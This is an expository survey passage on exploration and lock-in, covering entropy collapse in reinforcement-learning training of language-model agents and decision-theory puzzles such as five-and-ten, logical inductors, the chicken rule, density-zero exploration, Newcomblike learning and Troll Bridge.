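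- **Confidence on wrong answers.** *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the more severe the entropy collapse, the less well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is nearly certain of wrong answers hasn't learned the task.
- **Changes in behaviour.** In a later set of failed runs by Verma, the number of search turns per question jumped about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests an alarm at 1.5 times the normal number, as a rule of thumb.

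Sustained entropy doesn't prove that an agent is learning, either. After several changes, Verma's bug-fixing agent remained stable for 146 steps but didn't improve, apparently because the bugs were too hard for a model of its size.

### Changing the clipping limits

GRPO usually stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the probability has grown by 20% since the model sampled the answers. This limit hardly affects likely tokens. For example, a token at 90% can't grow by 20% without passing 100%. A token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%. If every batch of answers raised it exactly to the limit, it would need 22 batches to reach 50%.

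A treatment called *clip-higher* raises the upper limit to 28%, which cuts this to 16 batches, and leaves the lower limit at 20%. Xu and colleagues found that the updates the upper limit blocks would mostly have raised entropy, while those the lower limit blocks would mostly have reduced it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern. A developer who wants more entropy can therefore loosen the upper limit or tighten the lower one.

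In tests by Xu and colleagues, clip-higher raised average accuracy from 45.5% to 49.8%, though entropy still fell and fluctuated. Verma found that clip-higher only delayed the collapse of the Wikipedia agent, and a short test run could easily miss a delayed collapse.

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) lists clipping, the number of updates from old answers, and the diversity of the training data among the main influences on entropy.

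### Acting on individual tokens

An entropy bonus of fixed size pushes entropy up on every token throughout training, while the downward pressure on entropy changes as the model learns. Verma tried two sizes on the Wikipedia agent. The larger one turned the agent's output into noise, and the collapse came back with the smaller one.

Cui and colleagues instead target the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their *Clip-Cov* method skips the update for a small random selection of these tokens, while *KL-Cov* penalises changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. The *Recipe* for these methods in verl, a library for training language models, lists average gains over GRPO of 2.0 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

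Verma's Wikipedia agent kept its entropy between about 0.73 and 0.64 with Clip-Cov set to skip about 1 token in 5,000. This run also used clip-higher and a different reward, so Clip-Cov may not be the only cause. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another. But each test had only about 36 questions, so the gains amount to three more correct answers on the first set and two on the second. On one of these sets, the agent scored 66.7% in the small test but only 44.0% when Verma repeated the test with 500 questions.

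Xu and colleagues reweight every token. Their method, OPEFO, works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy.
2. Add up all the increases (U) and all the decreases (D) in the batch.
3. Calculate λ = (D − U)/(D + U).
4. Multiply the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ.

If D is 3 and U is 1, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5, so the estimated changes cancel out. The method needs no bonus that could overwhelm the reward.

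The table gives the results from Xu and colleagues for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 21.2% before training.

| Method | Updates per batch of answers | Average accuracy on six benchmarks | AIME24 problems solved within 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 8 | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| Clip-higher | 8 | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| KL-Cov | 8 | 50.5% | 60.1% |
| Clip-Cov | 8 | 50.7% | 59.0% |
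| Strict GRPO | 1 | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| OPEFO | 1 | 52.4% | 62.4% |

OPEFO beats ordinary GRPO by 6.9 points, but 4.6 of these come from the switch to strict GRPO, which does nothing to stop the collapse. Balancing the entropy changes adds the other 2.3. That figure is hard to interpret, because λ averaged only about 0.001 over the run, which would change a typical update by a tenth of a percent. Xu and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its accuracy on the same benchmarks, which tends to inflate all the scores. The safest conclusion from the table is that sampling fresh answers for each update, which took no longer per batch in their setup, is worth trying before any special entropy control.

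### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Once a model has almost stopped sampling a method, stronger exploration takes a long time to bring it back. If the method has a probability of 5%, a group of 16 answers includes it 56% of the time, but at 0.1% this falls to 1.6%. Returning to a saved copy of the model from before the collapse and continuing with different settings can therefore take less compute.

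Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Long-MDR* with a 9-billion-parameter model that researches questions on the web using text and images. Their program tracks moving averages of entropy and of the score for correct answers. It signals a collapse if entropy has dropped sharply while the score has stayed flat for several checks in a row. It then restores the last checkpoint from before the drop, strengthens the entropy bonus and lowers the learning rate. They don't use the stronger bonus from the start because early training already has plenty of exploration, and more could disrupt the good habits the model is forming.

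In the main run, they went back to step 20 and resumed training. Entropy eventually recovered, and the new continuation scored higher on validation questions than the original continuation. At step 25, it reached 42.3% on BrowseComp-V³, a test of web research with images. It is unclear how much the rollback contributed, because the learning rate changed at the same time and the model was allowed 75 rounds of tool use on the test. With 50 rounds, it scored 35.7%.

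A model that has finished learning can also set off this alarm, since its entropy is low and its score is flat. The restart tests whether the model has finished. If the new run scores clearly higher than the old one, the model had more to learn. If it levels off at the same score, the model may have reached its limit, or the extra exploration may have been too weak. The test is slow for agents like this one, which spent about 25 minutes per step just sampling answers during most of the run.

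A rollback can only recover methods that the earlier model still sampled. If every answer to a problem was already wrong at the checkpoint, the model needs easier problems, partial credit or examples from a stronger model. For the first five steps, Tai and colleagues used a stronger model to evaluate the tokens in imperfect answers. This gives the weaker model something to learn from even when all its answers fail. But this method also depends on what the weaker model already samples, because the stronger model evaluated only those tokens.

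## Agents that predict their own actions

Most of the learners described so far adjust their behaviour after each reward. Decision theorists also study agents that choose by reasoning. Such an agent is a program that knows its own code and has beliefs about what that code will output (*self-prediction*). It takes the action with the highest conditional expectation, but this can be undefined or arbitrary for an action the agent is certain not to take, as explained earlier. Self-prediction can also cause lock-in in a new way, because a valid proof may lead the agent to reject the better action.

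### Taking five when ten is on offer

In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take either $5 or $10, and its only goal is to get the most money. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a program that has access to its own code and the rules of the game and still takes the $5. The program spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10.

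Such a proof can exist even though taking 10 really does pay 10. Logic counts "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false, so if the agent takes 5, every statement that begins "if I take 10" is true, including "if I take 10, I get 0". Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, can make such a statement provable. Under the theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. In this case, S is the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0".

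1. Suppose S is provable. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes 5.
2. The first half of S is then true because taking 5 pays 5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take 10.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The system can prove this by going through the first two steps.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

Researchers call this a *spurious proof*. It is valid, but it doesn't show what the agent would get if it took 10. More time to think doesn't help, because the agent finds the proof only if it has enough time.

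An agent that looks for short proofs first will take the $10 in this simple game, because the genuine proofs are very short. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows that this can fail if the $10 comes at the end of a long calculation. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which these agents follow in a simplified form.) The genuine proof has to work through that calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it, so the agent can find the spurious one first and make the wrong choice.

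The trouble comes from comparing the action the agent takes with one it doesn't take. Fallenstein points out in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that an agent with a fixed target can avoid this. Suppose the agent acts only on a proof that its action will bring at least $7. It can't take the $5 on this basis, because it would then get only $5 and the proof's conclusion would be false. But this approach requires a way to choose the target. An agent that takes the $10 by default and switches to any action it can prove is better is comparing actions again, and it can fall for the same spurious proof.

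### Beliefs as market prices

Outside such toy problems, an agent usually can't prove what its actions will lead to and has to generalise from experience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the *logical inductor*, an algorithm that does this with mathematical statements. It is designed to give sensible probabilities to statements it has not yet had time to prove or refute. For large n, for example, it learns to give a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7". A deterministic program's output is also a mathematical fact, so an agent can use a logical inductor to predict its own choices.

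The probabilities work like prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The traders are simple programs that buy and sell shares, and a slow theorem-prover gradually settles the bets. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no efficient trading program can exploit, meaning that no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. ("Efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the round number.)

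This condition forces the market to correct a wrong price if a trader could keep making money from the error. It has no effect on a price that nobody can make or lose money on.

### A bet that is always void

Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* uses this gap to build a logical inductor that keeps an agent taking the $5 forever. The agent faces the five-and-ten problem once per round and chooses the action with the higher expected payoff under the market's prices.

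The construction requires bets that count only if the agent takes a certain action, which a trader can build from ordinary shares. Suppose market prices imply a 2% chance that the agent gets $10 if it takes 10. To bet against that outcome, a trader sells one share in "the agent takes 10 and gets 10" and buys 0.02 shares in "the agent takes 10". The sale brings in as much as the purchase costs. If the agent takes 5, all these shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If the agent takes 10 and gets 10, the trader pays out $1 and receives 2 cents, for a loss of 98 cents.

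If one trader holds most of the money in the market, it can use conditional bets in every round to keep the expected payoff of taking 5 at $5 and the expected payoff of taking 10 close to zero. For example, if the market gives taking 10 a 2% chance of paying $10 and otherwise nothing, taking 10 looks worth 20 cents, so the agent takes 5. The trader's bets about taking 5 were accurate and its bets about taking 10 are void, so it gets all its money back and can do the same in the next round.

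A second trader may correctly predict that taking 10 pays $10 and buy the conditional bet for 2 cents, but its bet is void too. It never earns anything, so it never has enough money to move the price. Since no trader makes a profit, the market still counts as a logical inductor, even though its price for the better action is badly wrong.

Garrabrant's argument proves that some logical inductors behave like this, not that all do. A commenter on the post asked whether a single rich trader was representative of the difficulty. Another replied that these markets are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. Another comment noted that this game is easy to fix, because the agent can prove what each action pays, and a logical inductor that stays consistent with what it has already proved will take the 10. The construction is more worrying when the agent can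 learn payoffs only from experience.

One reader also suggested making the market give every action a probability of at least ε before each decision. This would not hurt the rich trader, because its bets are void unless the agent actually takes 10, whatever probability the market gives that action.

### The chicken rule

For agents that search for proofs, Vladimir Nesov suggested a remedy known as the *chicken rule*, or "playing chicken with the universe". Before looking at payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action at once.

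This would make the proof's conclusion false. In a *sound* system, one that proves only true statements, no such proof can exist, so the rule is never triggered. The rule still works, because the agent can no longer prove "if I take 10, I get 0" merely from the fact that it won't take 10.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that the order in which an agent looks for proofs can have the same effect. In this model, the agent has a list of possible payoffs for each action and can ask an oracle whether any given statement is provable. For each action, it records the first listed payoff that it can prove, then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

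Suppose the list for taking 10 starts with 0 and the list for taking 5 starts with 5. If the agent could prove that it won't take 10, it could also prove that taking 10 yields 0. It would then record a payoff of 0 for taking 10 and 5 for taking 5, so it would take 5. A proof that it won't take 10 would therefore make its own conclusion true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Now suppose both lists start with the highest possible payoff. A proof that the agent won't take 10 would make it record that payoff for taking 10, and so take 10, which means a sound system can't contain the proof. Benson-Tilsen proves that if an agent knows only which actions and payoffs are possible, putting the highest payoff first on every list is the only search order that guarantees the best choice.

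Benson-Tilsen also has doubts about the rule, because it is designed to limit what the agent can know about itself. An agent that could edit its own code might delete the rule. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* replied that such an agent could see that deleting the rule would leave it unable to reason about its alternatives.

### An exploration clause

An agent that uses probabilities needs a different trigger, since it may never prove that it won't take an action. An *exploration clause* makes it take any action whose predicted probability falls below a threshold ε. Both remedies keep an agent from becoming sure that it won't take an action, because becoming sure would make it take that action. A proof-based agent can learn the payoff of taking 10 without ever taking it, so its rule works even if it is never triggered. But an agent that relies on a market has to take 10 from time to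 time, or the false bets about taking 10 are never settled.

Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat those rounds as a separate case and fail to apply what it learns from them to ordinary rounds. The clause ensures this, because an agent that confidently expected to explore an action would give that action a high probability, so the clause would not apply.

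In 2020 Garrabrant used a series of short algorithms that choose between left and right to illustrate how agents can use self-prediction. In the game below, going left always wins and going right wins half the time. P(left) is the probability that the agent's logical inductor assigns to the agent going left in the current round.

| Rule | Long-run behaviour in this game |
|---|---|
| Go left if P(left) is below 1/2, otherwise right | Goes left with probability 1/2, as far as any efficient predictor can tell |
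| Go left if P(left) is below p, otherwise right | Goes left with probability p, in the same sense |
| Go whichever way is more likely to win, given that the agent goes that way | May go right forever |
| Take any direction with a probability below ε, otherwise follow the third rule | Goes left with probability 1 − ε |
| Take any direction with a probability below ε, otherwise go left with the probability of having gone left, given a win | Goes left with probability 1 − ε |

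The first two rules produce something like randomness without a coin flip. If P(left) stayed below 1/2, the agent would go left every time, and traders could profit by buying shares in "left". If it stayed above 1/2, they could profit by selling them. So the price has to hover around 1/2. The agent may still go the same way for a very long time, but no efficient trader can predict its choices well enough to profit indefinitely.

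The third rule has the same weakness as the agent in the five-and-ten problem. If the market assigns going left almost no chance of winning, the agent always goes right and never finds out whether that estimate is wrong.

The exploration clause in the fourth rule breaks this pattern. Let ε be 1%. As long as left looks bad, the agent goes left only when P(left) drops below 1%, and by the same reasoning as before, the price hovers around 1%. The agent therefore goes left and wins in about one round in a hundred. A trader that sells one conditional bet per round at 2 cents loses 98 cents each time this happens, or about 1 cent per round on average. If it starts with $1,000, it is bankrupt after about 100,000 rounds. Once the false price is gone, the agent goes right only to explore. It gives up half a win in each exploratory round, or about five wins per thousand rounds.

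The fifth rule doesn't compare the two directions at all. The agent asks which way it probably went, supposing that it won, and copies the answer. If it goes left with probability p and its beliefs are accurate, then

P(left, given a win) = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p).

Starting from p = 0.5, repeated copying gives 0.67, 0.80, 0.89 and so on. Each step doubles the odds of going left, so the agent shifts gradually instead of jumping to the better action. But doubling odds of zero leaves them at zero, so an agent at p = 0 stays there, as it did under the linear reward-inaction rule. The exploration clause lets the agent leave p = 0, and from p = 0.01, seven doublings make left the more likely choice.

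In these models, later rounds often represent agents with more computing power. An agent can therefore learn from what simpler versions of itself found by exploring, even if it faces its own decision only once.

### Why a shrinking threshold fails

A constant ε permanently reduces the agent's performance, which is a reason to let the threshold shrink over time. But ε = 1/n shrinks too fast for a logical inductor, even though it passes the summation test from the earlier section because the sum of 1/n over all rounds is infinite.

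The simple learners in that section kept one average for each action, so a try in any round corrected the estimate for every round. The market can have a different price for each round. *Density Zero Exploration*, which writes up an idea of Garrabrant's, considers a rich trader that makes left look bad only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If the agent explores at random with probability 1/n in round n, the expected number of explorations in those rounds is

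1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

The chance that the agent never explores in a round that is a power of 2 is about 29%, and the chance that it explores in even one such round from round 1,024 onwards is below 0.2%. The agent explores infinitely often in other rounds, but the trader loses no money when it does. If the important rounds happen to be the powers of 2, the agent keeps making the wrong choice in those rounds.

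An exploration clause that depends on the market's own prediction is even easier to defeat. A second trader can buy shares in "the agent goes left" only in those rounds and hold the price slightly above 1/n, so that the clause never applies. The shares end up worthless, but buying one in each of these rounds costs only a little over $1 in total. The rich trader's bets stay void, so the error is never corrected.

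Powers of 2 are only an example. If ε goes to zero at any rate that traders can compute quickly, they can pick out rounds so sparse that their values of ε have a finite sum. The agent therefore has to meet a stricter condition, that its exploration probabilities have an infinite sum over every infinite set of rounds that an efficient program can pick out.

### Exploring less and less, but everywhere

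*Density-zero exploration* meets this stricter test while the share of exploratory rounds goes to zero. It works as follows:

1. List all the sets of rounds that an efficient program can pick out.
2. Give each set X a positive weight p(X), so that the weights add up to 1.
3. In each round, find the sets that contain it. If the round is the kth member of X, that set contributes p(X)/k to the probability of exploring.
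4. Add up the contributions and explore with that probability.

Suppose there were only two sets, each with a weight of 1/2. One contains all rounds, and the other contains the rounds that are powers of 2 (2, 4, 8 and so on). Round 1,024 is the 1,024th round in the first set and the tenth in the second, so the agent explores there with probability 0.5/1,024 + 0.5/10, or about 5%. Round 1,025 is only in the first set, so the probability there is about 0.05%.

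The exploration probabilities for the rounds in any infinite set X add up to at least p(X) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite. A trader that spreads a false belief about all the rounds in X will therefore keep losing money. But the probability of exploring in any single round approaches zero over time, because each set's contribution shrinks and the weights add up to only 1. The full schedule is computable, but not quickly. If it were quickly computable, the traders could again find a sparse set of rounds on which it fails.

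The guarantee holds only in the limit. For a set with a weight of 1/1,000, the agent has to go through about 10⁴³⁴ of its rounds before the set adds a total of one expected exploration. The method isn't a practical schedule, but it shows that an agent can correct such errors and still stop exploring in almost all rounds.

*A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* raises a further problem for exploration that depends on the market's predictions. The natural argument that such exploration happens infinitely often can fail when results arrive late. The argument is that otherwise a trader could make unlimited money by selling shares in "the agent explores this round". This works if the trader soon learns whether the agent explored. But suppose the result for round n arrives only around round 2n. A trader that sells in every round builds up ever more unsettled shares, so its possible debts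 grow without limit. A trader that waits for each bet to be settled sells only in rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on. At a price of 1/n per share, it earns no more than $1 in total.

The post's author later withdrew most of this objection, leaving only the case where no easily computed series of rounds has results that arrive soon enough. If such a series exists, density-zero exploration gives it an infinite sum of its own. With the two weights above, the cautious trader could sell its shares for at least 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on, which adds up to an unlimited amount.

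### Should a deliberating agent have such probabilities?

An exploration clause assumes that an agent can assign probabilities to its own actions while it is still deciding. Philosophers have disagreed about this since at least the 1970s. *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (Herrmann, 2023) reviews the debate between those who hold that "deliberation crowds out prediction" and those who see no conflict between the two.

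Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent doesn't need probabilities for its own actions when deciding, because it should choose the act it likes most, however probable that act is. He also argued that, unlike other probabilities, these can't show up in betting behaviour. Suppose someone offers the agent in the five-and-ten problem a bet that it will take the 5. The agent can guarantee that it wins, so it accepts if the net gain is above $5 and declines if it is less. Whether it has to stake $1 or $1,000 makes no difference, so its choices don't reveal how probable it thinks it is that it will take the 5.

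If Spohn is right, the agent assigns no probabilities to its own actions, so an exploration clause can't depend on them. The agent also never divides by the probability of an action, so the 0/0 problem doesn't come up. If the agent needs to learn what its actions lead to, a designer would still have to make it explore, for example by letting a coin toss decide some rounds.

Isaac Levi's main objection to self-prediction is that it leaves the agent nothing to choose. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi considers an agent that is sure it will choose rationally. If this agent assigns probabilities to its own acts, it must assign zero to every act it considers worse than the best. But the agent then no longer sees those acts as real possibilities, so they aren't options. Only the best acts remain, and principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. Frederic Schick had made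 a similar argument in 1979 that doesn't require the agent to think it is rational. The agent only has to know the rule by which it chooses and be able to work out the result.

The five-and-ten problem looks like a case of what Levi feared, since the agent foresees that it won't take the 10 and then has no sensible way to assess taking it. An exploration clause avoids the conclusion by making one of the assumptions false. The agent knows its own rule but can't be certain which action it will produce, so every action stays possible. However, the agent sometimes takes an action it considers worse, which Levi's rational agent would never do.

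James Joyce replied to Levi in 2002 that an agent becomes certain of its act only when it has finished deliberating. Until then, its probabilities for its possible acts can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and they change as it weighs its options. Joyce also thinks an agent needs such probabilities to see an act as under its control, because it has to believe that deciding on the act would bring it about. An agent that is certain it won't do something can still regard it as an option, since nothing outside the agent stops it from changing its mind.

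Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, reviews the arguments against self-prediction and rejects them all. He argues, for example, that you can be certain you will choose the red wine and still be able to choose the white. He objects to the betting arguments because offering someone a bet on their own choice can change that choice, which makes the bet a poor measure of how likely they thought the choice was. Something similar happens in Garrabrant's market, where prices meant to measure the agent's expectations also determine its choice.

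For Joyce and Hájek, an agent that is certain of what it will do still has all its options, so it doesn't need an exploration clause to keep them open. It may still need one to learn what those options would lead to.

*Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that Joyce and his opponents often mean different things by "belief", "intention" and "prediction", and agree on more than they seem to. Herrmann takes a middle position, close to Joyce's on when an agent can be certain of its action and to Levi's on what that certainty involves. While an agent is still learning what matters to its decision, it should be unsure what it will do. It has control over an act if learning that the act is better makes the agent more likely to perform it. Once the agent has settled the question, it can be certain, and it has then really ruled out the alternatives. On this account, the agent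 in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong by ruling out the $10 before it has any evidence about it. The exploration clause keeps that option open long enough for the agent to get the evidence.

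## When an exploratory choice teaches the wrong lesson

When an agent explores, it sees what follows an action nobody expected it to take. The result may differ if the agent takes that action reliably, because people and other programs respond to what they expect the agent to do. An agent can therefore try every action many times, record the results accurately and still settle on a worse action.

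*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both. The careful days have fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, which seems to show that careful driving is better. But if the manufacturer then makes every car careful, other drivers learn that they can cut these cars off. Journeys become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial correctly measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but not the effect of always driving carefully, which changes how other drivers behave.

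### A reward for being predictable

Scott Garrabrant built a variant of the five-and-ten problem in which an exploration clause leads the agent to the wrong choice. The agent gets the $5 or $10 it takes, plus $100 times the probability that its own logical inductor assigned to it taking the $5. It resembles *Newcomb's problem*, in which a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller sum untouched.

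An agent that always took the 5 would get $105 per round once the predictions became accurate, and one that always took the 10 would get $10. Now suppose the agent takes the action that looks better in 99% of rounds and the other one in 1%, and the logical inductor can't tell which rounds are exploratory.

1. The agent starts out usually taking the 5. The inductor gives this a probability of 0.99, which is worth $99, so the agent gets $104 in an ordinary round.
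2. In an exploratory round it takes the 10. The inductor did not foresee this, so the prediction is still worth $99 and the agent gets $109.
3. The agent concludes that taking the 10 is worth $5 more, and it switches.
4. The inductor learns about the switch, and the probability of taking the 5 falls to 0.01. The agent now gets $11 in an ordinary round.
5. When it explores by taking the 5, it gets $6. This confirms that the 10 is better, so it doesn't switch back.

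| What the agent usually takes | Probability given to taking the 5 | Reward for taking the 5 | Reward for taking the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 | 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
| The 10 | 0.01 | $6 | $11 |

Exploration lets the agent compare the two rewards within a row, and in both rows the 10 is worth $5 more. But the agent's usual behaviour determines which row it is in, and the difference between $104 and $11 matters far more. An agent that tossed a fair coin every round would average $57.50, over five times as much as the agent that learned from its results.

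The agent keeps taking both actions, so it isn't locked in, and both actions pass the summation test. It also correctly estimates the reward for each action in an exploratory round, and it can see in its records that its rewards have fallen. But it already knows the prediction when it chooses, so it treats the prediction as fixed and never counts the fall as a consequence of taking the 10.

The same thing happens in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The agent plays against an imitator that predicts how likely the agent is to cooperate and cooperates with the same probability, c. Cooperating then pays the agent 2c on average, and defecting pays

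3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c.

Defecting gives the agent 1 more reward than cooperating for every value of c. If the agent usually cooperates and c is 0.99, it gets 1.98 in ordinary rounds and 2.98 when it explores by defecting. It therefore learns to defect, the imitator follows, and the agent's usual reward drops to 1.02.

### Which policies a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues study what reinforcement learners do when rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. Their learners estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. The results use an idea from decision theory called *ratifiability*. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward available, given that the agent follows that policy.

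In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability p and two boxes otherwise. One box pays 10p on average and two boxes pay 5 + 10p. Two boxes are always worth 5 more, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take two boxes every time, which earns 5 per round. But the average reward of the whole policy is

p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box and earns 10.

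Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate for every action, the policy it converges to is strongly ratifiable. Standard methods such as Q-learning develop accurate estimates if they try every action infinitely often, use suitable learning rates, and face rewards that change smoothly with the policy. They therefore can't converge to taking one box, even though that policy earns twice as much.

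If the learner tries some actions only finitely often, its final policy only has to be *weakly ratifiable*, meaning that all the actions it still takes have the same expected reward, with no condition on the others. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including taking one box every time. An agent that stopped exploring at the right moment could therefore keep the better policy forever. Exploring forever rules out that outcome here, but stopping is not a remedy, because the agent could just as easily stop at the wrong moment and keep a worse policy.

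Exploration can also keep a learner on a bad policy when a better one is strongly ratifiable too. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they choose differently, and the opponent always follows the same policy as the agent. If the agent chooses b in 99% of rounds, choosing b earns 0.99 on average and choosing a earns only 0.02, because the opponent rarely explores in the same round. The agent therefore has no reason to switch, although always choosing a would earn twice as much as always choosing b.

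Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach one. In *Death in Damascus*, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to each city with the probability that the traveller's policy assigns to that city. The traveller gets 10 for avoiding Death and 0 otherwise. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns 5 on average. An agent that takes the better-looking action in 99% of rounds can't follow that policy. Whichever city it favours soon looks worse, so it keeps switching and earns only about 0.2 per round (20 × 0.99 × 0.01).

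A softmax learner can mix its actions more evenly. In a version of the problem where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In simulations, softmax learners reliably found this policy if their temperature fell slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which lowering the temperature slowly doesn't help. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time, but learning pushes the agent away from this policy when it gets close. They prove that the agent's policy almost surely never converges.

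They suspect that in some problems even the share of rounds spent on each action may never settle. Their example is rock-paper-scissors with a penalty of 10 for losing, played against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities. In five simulated runs with 1% exploration, the agent favoured one move after another, for longer and longer periods.

### A bridge that punishes exploration

In the problems so far, others fail to foresee the exploration. In *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, a troll punishes the agent for exploring. The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying where it is, but if it crosses for a "dumb reason", the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Exploring counts as a dumb reason, but the agent can cross safely if it does so because crossing looks like the better action.

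An ordinary learner might keep an average payoff for each action. *Musings on Exploration* uses payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion. If the agent's starting estimate for crossing is 0.9, it crosses on purpose, gets 1 and keeps crossing. If the estimate is 0.4, it crosses only when it explores. The bridge blows up every time it does, and each explosion lowers the estimate further. The agent could cross safely if it chose to, but it will never learn this by exploring.

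For an agent that reasons about its own code, a high starting estimate is no protection. Suppose the agent explores in a small share of rounds and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff. It also gives a probability of 1 to anything it can prove. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing gives me −10.
2. I then expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. If I cross anyway, it can't be because crossing looked better, so I must be exploring. (The only other explanation is that my logic is inconsistent, and the troll punishes that too.)
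3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I do get −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing gives me −10, it is true. By Löb's theorem, I can prove it.

After that, the agent crosses only when it explores. The size of the loss hardly matters. If an explosion meant a loss of 0.000001 and a safe crossing gave a reward of 10, the agent would still stay, because it is certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses and so doesn't weigh the possible reward against the loss. An agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, receiving 10 in each round, and then stop when it finds the proof.

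The proof depends on the exploration clause or chicken rule. That rule prevents the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, but here it supplies the "dumb reason" in step 2. Dropping it would bring back the spurious proofs, which *Troll Bridge* describes as much more common.

*Musings on Exploration* argues that the test is unfair because learning cause and effect depends heavily on randomised trials, and the troll punishes exactly those. A troll could also defeat most bandit algorithms, for example by blowing up the bridge whenever an agent's bonus for uncertainty is high. It could even punish people for thinking they feel like trying something unusual. This is a good defence of the ordinary learner, which responds sensibly to the results it gets, but it is less convincing for the reasoning agent, which stops crossing because of an argument about itself even though it may have a long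 record of safe crossings.

One commenter finds the argument against crossing reasonable. An agent that acts only on proof can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so perhaps it should stay off a bridge that is safe only if that logic is consistent. The reply compares the agent to a chess player who rejects a move because only a bad player would make it, and a bad player would then lose. It says the player should first work out what the move leads to. The comparison seems right for an agent that uses probabilities, since it could treat the explosion as a small risk and cross.

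### What a trial should measure

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should choose the action with the best effects, and the theory's supporters can reply that exploration measures the right thing. In Garrabrant's game, the prediction is already fixed when the agent acts, so the agent can't change how much it adds to the payoff. If it adds $99, taking the $10 brings $109 and taking the $5 brings $104.

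On this view, ignoring the link between the agent's habits and the prediction is an advantage. When doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, people who take it often die, even if it works. Researchers assign the drug at random to break the link between the treatment and the reasons for giving it. Random exploration similarly breaks the link between an agent's actions and its reasons for taking them.

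An evidential decision theorist asks instead what the agent should expect, given that it takes the 5 as its ordinary choice. Agents that ordinarily take the 5 get $104, and agents that ordinarily take the 10 get $11. The exploratory rounds are the wrong sample for this question, because the agent isn't choosing in its ordinary way. Garrabrant's agent is evidential in form, since it compares conditional expectations. But it knows the prediction and learns from unpredictable trials, so its conditional expectations match the causal effects, and it acts as causal decision theory recommends.

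The two sides disagree much less about which policy to give an agent. If the manufacturer's choice of a driving policy changes how other drivers behave, that change is an effect of the choice, and a causal decision theorist counts it too. They disagree about what an agent should do when it makes a single choice after others have formed their expectations. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests that a causal agent that might later face a Newcomb-like problem should want to change its decision rule beforehand.

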